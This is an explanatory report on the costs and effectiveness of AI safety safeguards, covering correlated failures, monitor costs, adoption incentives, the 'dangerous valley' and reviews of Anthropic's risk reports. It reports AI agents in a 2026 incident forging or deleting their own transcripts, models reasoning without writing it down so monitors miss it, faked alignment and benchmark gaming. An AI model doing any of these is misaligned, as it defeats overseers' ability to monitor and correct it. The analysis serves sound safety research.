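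*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much overlap between safeguards' failures can matter. In its example, ten safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, and a disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of a disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the safeguards always fail together, the same as with a single safeguard.

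Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or a model that pretends to be aligned. The three cheap techniques shared almost all of their weaknesses: RLHF, a version of RLHF that uses AI feedback, and "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. All three are additions to the standard training process and rely on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

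The two expensive techniques, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, had fewer of these weaknesses. Scientist AI would build systems that explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. Iterated amplification has a person break tasks into parts for AI assistants, then trains a stronger AI on the results. Two techniques with moderate costs had largely complementary weaknesses. One has AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and the other directly alters a model's internal representations. Dung and Mai think combining these two could be promising, if they are compatible.

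If this is right, a developer that fills its budget with several cheap training methods will get less protection than the sum of their individual effects suggests. It might do better with one method that is less effective on its own but fails under different conditions. But the evidence is weak. The comparison is theoretical, its authors call it exploratory, and it omits monitoring, which is a large part of what developers now pay for. For iterated amplification, its text describes risks of deception and collusion between AI systems, but its summary table lists the technique as safe from both.

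According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore structured ways of using safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk, including how well the safeguards work together.

### Signs of a false estimate

An estimate that leaves out installation time can be badly wrong even if every measurement in it is correct. Without installation time, the cheaper monitor in the example seems to add half a month of delay, and a developer would think a two-month lead was enough to use it, when it needs three months.

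Another warning sign is that the work a safety technique requires has been measured only on small models. Canale proved that such measurements underestimate how quickly the work grows with model size, assuming the total is a sum of parts that each grow as a fixed power of size. This happens because a part that grows quickly may be too small to notice at first. Suppose one part takes 10 hours on a small model and grows with the square root of model size, while another takes 0.1 hours and grows with size to the power 1.5. A model ten times larger needs about 35 hours of work. Extending the trend from these two models gives about 410 hours for a model 1,000 times the size of the first. The true figure would be about 3,480 hours, because the second part makes up most of the work at that size.

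Real costs may not follow this pattern, and some problems become easier as models get larger. In the studies Canale collected, larger models tended to be more sycophantic, but they were better at judging how likely their answers were to be right. The results on jailbreaks were mixed. Most of these studies compared only two to five model sizes from one family, so a developer can't safely assume which direction the error is in.

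Small models can still be useful if researchers test several sizes and track how the results change with size. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) recommends fitting these trends on a few small models to predict how many labeled examples a probe will need on a larger one and how well it can perform. A team can then drop a design that is predicted to miss its target before paying to train it on the largest model. However, the method relies on specially built datasets with up to a million labels, because the public datasets tested were inadequate.

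A safeguard's cost may also be underestimated because its developers tested it on tidy data. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied an alarm that warns when the traffic reaching a classifier has changed. Without recalibration on similar traffic, its false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high on the varied traffic of a real product. The time staff spend investigating false alarms is part of the safeguard's cost.

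Leong also found that some monitors fail without visible error when a developer tries to save money on them. These monitors reason before they give a score. If their output limit is too tight, they run out of room before giving the score, and the software records the empty response as a default score. If that default is low, the monitor will appear to be cheap and to raise few false alarms, even though it has stopped checking.

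The reduction in risk is usually harder to estimate than the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, found limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and wide differences in how much developers disclose about them. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* had noted that there were few shared measures of how mature a safeguard is. A figure such as "4 points" is therefore a judgment, and a decision-maker has reason to doubt it if it comes without a range.

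Testing a technique before choosing it can be worthwhile. Suppose the cheaper version of C is new and might not work on the latest model, while A and B are certain to work. B and C are the better choice only if C has less than a 25% chance of failing. At 40%, their expected saving is 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4 points, so the developer should stay with A and B, which save 5. If a test could show beforehand whether C works, the developer would choose B and C when it does and A and B when it doesn't, for an expected saving of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6 points. The test is therefore worth 0.6 points, as long as it doesn't delay the decision. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about slowing AI development as a whole. The productivity of safety research is unknown, and in the paper's model, stronger evidence about it reduces what customers have to give up.

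### What to ask for before deciding

A decision-maker who has to approve or reject a technique should ask for:

- the installation time, preferably from a rehearsal on the previous model, including approvals and changes to products;
- the slowdown across all of the company's work, with the number of months it will last;
- test results on the new model, or on several smaller ones if it isn't finished, along with the chance that the technique fails;
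- the rate of false alarms on real traffic, and proof that the safeguard was running when it raised none;
- the failures it would catch that the other chosen safeguards would miss;
- low and high estimates of the lead, with the reserve and the share that the leadership is willing to spend;
- the safeguard that the developer would have to give up to make room for this one;
- the smallest error in any of these figures that would reverse the decision.

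## Checking that low cost leads to use and use lowers risk

The arithmetic in the last section makes research on lower-cost safeguards look valuable, but it assumes that developers choose the safeguards that reduce risk most for their cost, that installing a safeguard lowers the overall danger, and that effective techniques already exist and only their cost keeps them out of use. Any of these assumptions can be false, and staff or outsiders can look for signs that one is.

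### When cost decides what a developer adopts

Cost is a good guide to adoption in the two situations that Shlegeris of Redwood Research considers, one with a careful developer short of time and the other with a less careful developer whose staff can bargain for safeguards. The careful developer can't stop, perhaps because it is a year ahead of a competitor and thinks losing that lead would be a disaster, so it will gladly adopt a lower-cost technique.

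At the less careful company, valuable employees have influence because they might quit. They will pick the measures that reduce risk the most for the cost the company has agreed to accept, and because they work there, they can check whether it does what it agreed to.

Cost predicts much less about which techniques a company will use when the company is trying to satisfy people with other beliefs or priorities. Outside risk assessors have to focus on what they can justify to their audience, so the company will focus on that too. Legislators have to choose measures in advance and need ones an inspector can verify, and lobbyists may change those measures before the law passes. Shlegeris thinks such cases are plausibly more important than simple bargains.

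A law could in principle avoid the problem by capping the yearly probability of an AI takeover and letting each company find the cheapest way to stay under the cap. Shlegeris doubts this will happen. He expects companies to impose a takeover risk of roughly 10 or 20% a year, and a government that believed those figures would demand much more than a cap. If a company did pass such an official test, he would almost certainly conclude that its risk assessment was wrong.

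Under outside pressure, a measure's chances of adoption depend on how easy it is to explain, which groups happen to like it and whether outsiders can verify it. Anthropic's decision to give a METR team employee-like access does well on all three. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. The White House Accord had just committed the companies to outside evaluation, and anyone can check whether METR publishes its reports.

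A visible safety measure may do little to lower risk. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. The point about authority is the strongest, since evaluators who can't delay a release can only inform the people who decide on it. But METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic, so its access isn't just for show.

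Some safeguards go unused even though they are affordable and would have worked. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes an example from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in. By the time of the report, OpenAI had a system that monitored its models' written reasoning. If it had been running during the incident, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. OpenAI was using the system soon afterwards, so it could evidently afford it. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two research fellows who have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, made a more general complaint, that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

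A safeguard that a company has adopted may still cover less than people assume. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

If cost doesn't decide which safeguards a company adopts, it will run a cheap, tested safeguard on only some of the systems that safeguard could protect, while paying more for measures that outsiders can see. A safety team can check for this by listing the share of training runs, tests and internal agents that each safeguard covers.

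### Lowering the tax or raising the budget

Shlegeris now puts more weight on asking companies for larger sacrifices, but he still thinks a few employees could remove a lot of risk by installing techniques that require few resources. Company staff often complain that safety researchers propose impractical things, and looking at the problem from the company's side taught him to avoid that. He worries that it also made him focus too much on what people with little influence can do, rather than on how to cause major changes in companies' behavior.

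A larger budget can pay for any technique. It can also pay for not training or releasing a model whose risks the company can't control, which is the one measure that research can't make cheap. Producing evidence is one way to raise the budget. If leaders share their critics' values but underestimate a danger, a convincing experiment will make them willing to spend more, and they will probably be grateful for it.

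A company that is mainly responding to outsiders has no general safety budget to raise. Campaigners have to demand particular measures, or try to steer the company's wish to look safe towards something that works. This is one reason Shlegeris has favoured AI control, a set of methods meant to stop a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. Outsiders can test these methods more reliably than they can test whether a model is aligned, so a company that isn't very sincere about safety has less room to implement them badly.

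Lowering the cost of safety techniques has the advantage that nobody has to change their mind. Leaders who speak in favour of caution may not put much money or time into it. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's accelerating progress with Amodei's calls to slow down. Amodei had asked companies to slow down together, so the acceleration didn't break a promise, but it suggests that leaders can support caution for a long time before they accept months of delay.

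### The dangerous valley

A safeguard can increase the danger if it persuades a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the dangerous valley in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. Releasing a model that is very likely to cause a catastrophe is bad even for its developer, while releasing a very safe one benefits nearly everyone. Models between these extremes are safe enough for the developer to profit from but too dangerous for society, because the developer receives much of the benefit and bears only a small part of the harm.

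Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model brings 20 units of benefit, of which the developer gets 10. In a catastrophe, the developer would lose 100 units and society as a whole, including the developer, would lose 1,000. The developer gains from a release if the probability of catastrophe is below 10/100, or 10%, but society gains only if it is below 20/1,000, or 2%.

| Safeguard | Probability of catastrophe if released | Developer's expected gain from release | Does the developer release it? | Result for society |
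|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | −5 | No | 0 |
| Moderate | 5% | +5 | Yes | −30 |
| Strong | 1% | +9 | Yes | +10 |

The moderate safeguard removes two thirds of the danger from the model but leaves society 30 units worse off than no safeguard would. Making a safeguard cheaper can also leave society worse off. If the moderate safeguard cost the developer 6 units, the developer would lose 1 unit by releasing the model, so it would keep the model back. If researchers then cut the cost to 1 unit, the developer would gain 4 units by releasing the model and would do so.

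This happens only when the developer would otherwise have waited. If the model's initial risk had been 8%, the developer would have released it without any safeguard, at a loss to society of 60 units, and the moderate safeguard would have halved that loss. A partial safeguard therefore does much more good at a company that will release its model regardless, because rivals are close, than at one that is still hesitating.

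The cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 let Anthropic sell a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, which it had held back. Whether society gained depends on how much danger remained despite the safeguards, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

The same problem can arise when a company decides whether to start or continue training, because a sufficiently capable model may be dangerous even before its release. A developer can also enter the valley by overestimating how well its safeguards work.

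Guest and colleagues suggest several remedies. Under a licensing system, a regulator could block a release that the developer wants but society shouldn't accept. Under a "windfall clause", developers would redistribute profits above a very high threshold. If the developer in the example could keep only 5 of its 10 units, it would release the model only at a risk below 5%, so the valley would run from 2 to 5% instead of 2 to 10%. Governments could also limit who has access to the largest computing clusters, and developers could protect their models better against theft, so that fewer companies or thieves could make the decision alone. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that restricting computing power might concentrate power in a few hands.

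A safety technique can also do harm by making people complacent. Guest and colleagues argue that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft failed to use existing safety training to make its Bing chatbot, Sydney, less blatantly misaligned. The chatbot's behavior made many more people aware of the problem without causing much harm. A fix might have reassured them about future systems on which it wouldn't work. The Hugging Face break-in in 2026 also raised awareness, but it harmed another company. A developer can't responsibly leave faults in place as a warning, but it can make clear when a technique may stop working on more capable models, as Guest and colleagues recommend.

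A company may be in the valley if it uses each new safeguard to justify a riskier step, so that its estimate of the remaining risk stays level or rises. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* raised the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low", although the company had added many safeguards in the meantime. More capable models may well explain the rise, and such broad categories can't show whether the safeguards encouraged anyone to take more risk. It would be more informative if the company recorded, at each decision, what it would have done without the safeguard.

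### When only careful companies adopt

Some advocates of regulation argue that without it, safety research can backfire. As long as safeguards are optional, careful companies adopt them and slow down, while reckless ones don't. Better models attract more investment and speed up research on their successors, so a small difference in speed grows. Eventually the leading company is more reckless than the one that would have led if nobody had developed the safeguards. The danger in the race models described earlier comes from rivals changing their behavior, but this one arises even if they carry on as before.

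Suppose that a careful company and a reckless one are equally likely to be the first to build a dangerously capable model, and that only the first such model matters. The careful company's model would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the reckless company's a 20% chance, so the overall risk is 15%. A new safeguard halves the risk of any model that has it. These figures are invented too:

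| Who adopts the safeguard | Chance that the careful company is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 15% |
| Only the careful company, at a high cost in time | 20% | 17% |
| Only the careful company, at a low cost in time | 45% | 13.3% |
| Both companies, at a low cost in time | 50% | 7.5% |

The slow version raises the overall risk even though it works as intended. It would lower the risk only if the careful company kept more than a one in three chance of being first.

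The weakest step in this argument is the claim that careful companies fall behind. The top companies' models have remained similar in ability despite the companies' differences over safety, and Anthropic, which has documented its safeguards at length, was speeding up in the autumn of 2026. That may be because most safeguards companies have adopted so far had low costs, in which case the argument could still apply to high-cost ones.

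The difference between the last two rows of the table is the main reply to the argument. If making AI safe costs little, proponents of Plan C expect that a leading company could give its solution to competitors and they would use it. If the solution costs a lot, the competitors racing hardest will refuse it and may overtake a leader that keeps using it. The leader would then need rules that bind everyone, or some other way to stop its competitors. Rivals might implement even a low-cost solution badly, although a company that wants to stay ahead has an obvious motive for believing this.

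Low cost isn't enough for a technique to spread, because rivals also have to learn how it works. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains that competitors face social and legal difficulties in sharing details privately. Their researchers instead read one another's papers, system cards and risk reports, which often lack the detail needed to reproduce a method on their own systems. Commercial secrecy makes this worse. Anthropic told METR that its cuts to the November assessment of its research speed were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The same concern could stop a developer from publishing the details of a good monitor, and rivals might then take months to reinvent it even if it costs little to run.

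Cotra doesn't expect companies acting separately to keep the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. The industry will probably need shared technical standards, enforced on every company and across borders. Techniques that take little time would help here too, since companies have less reason to fight a standard they can meet in two weeks than one that takes six months.

Uneven adoption is easy to spot when one company has published a low-cost safeguard in enough detail for others to use, and its competitors' next models come out without it. It is most worrying when those competitors are also strengthening their position.

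### Whether the techniques work

The remaining assumption is that effective techniques already exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August argues from eight claims that misalignment poses little danger. Some are about the models, which Anthropic considers unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Others are about the safeguards, which Anthropic considers only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

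Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk from the models of July 2026 was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

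The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. Jurkovic and colleagues had less access than METR's later teams, so their criticism applies to the evidence in the report, and Anthropic may have had better evidence elsewhere.

If models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, that protection will weaken as they improve, and cheaper safeguards can make up for it only if they work. That may happen soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research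 was very low.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, could offer a more direct check. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models' mechanisms completely, which has proved difficult. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to help immediately or within six to 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. But the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A year earlier, Smith and colleagues described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

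Meanwhile, a simpler kind of monitoring, based on a model's answers and written reasoning, may be getting worse. It misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Models may also tamper with what they write. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents researched how to forge, edit or delete their own transcripts. Henry reports that METR found they had succeeded in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All of these changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. More generally, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood,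 and some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

For people who find this evidence persuasive, the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to manage the risk of losing control, however much they spend. Cotra calls this an open scientific problem. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may simply have been trained to game the test. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that opinions of Anthropic depend on whether its approaches can solve these problems. If they can, competent operations and real concern for safety may be enough, but if the problems go well beyond those approaches, the outlook looks grim for every company.

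A reader of Shlegeris's essay raised a more specific doubt about control techniques. Many monitors can be attacked, the reader argued, so models with better hacking skills could undo much of what low-cost techniques achieve.

The reply is that researchers have to work on cost and effectiveness together, because a technique helps only if developers use it and it works:

expected reduction in risk = chance of use × chance that it works × reduction if it works

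Suppose a monitor would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if it worked. A developer has an 80% chance of using it, but it has only a 10% chance of working, so the expected reduction is 0.8 points. If research made the monitor so easy to run that every developer used it, the expected reduction would rise to 1 point. Doubling the chance that it works would instead raise it to 1.6 points, so effectiveness is the bigger obstacle for this monitor. But if the more reliable version were so slow that the chance of use fell to 30%, the expected reduction would be only 0.6 points, less than with the original monitor.

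Cost and effectiveness also affect each other. A company can run a cheap monitor on everything, but it may have to run an expensive one only on samples and miss rare failures. Daily use of a technique exposes problems that its designers didn't think to test for. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, improved while in use.

That example is less encouraging about misalignment, because the classifiers defend against jailbreaks. A company can pay people to attempt jailbreaks and learn quickly whether they succeed. It has no misaligned next-generation model to test against, and researchers who build an imitation may leave out what would make the real one dangerous. Daily use therefore provides much less feedback about misalignment than about misuse.

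Effectiveness is probably the bottleneck if a developer's argument for safety would fail once its models became more capable. A reviewer can test this by assuming that the model has every dangerous ability it now seems to lack, then checking how much of the argument still holds. Another sign is that failures are found through complaints or searches of old records instead of by the monitor that should have caught them. Anthropic found its own models' intrusions by searching old records, but the tests where they occurred had no real-time monitoring, so that failure is better evidence of where the company had installed its safeguards than of whether they worked.
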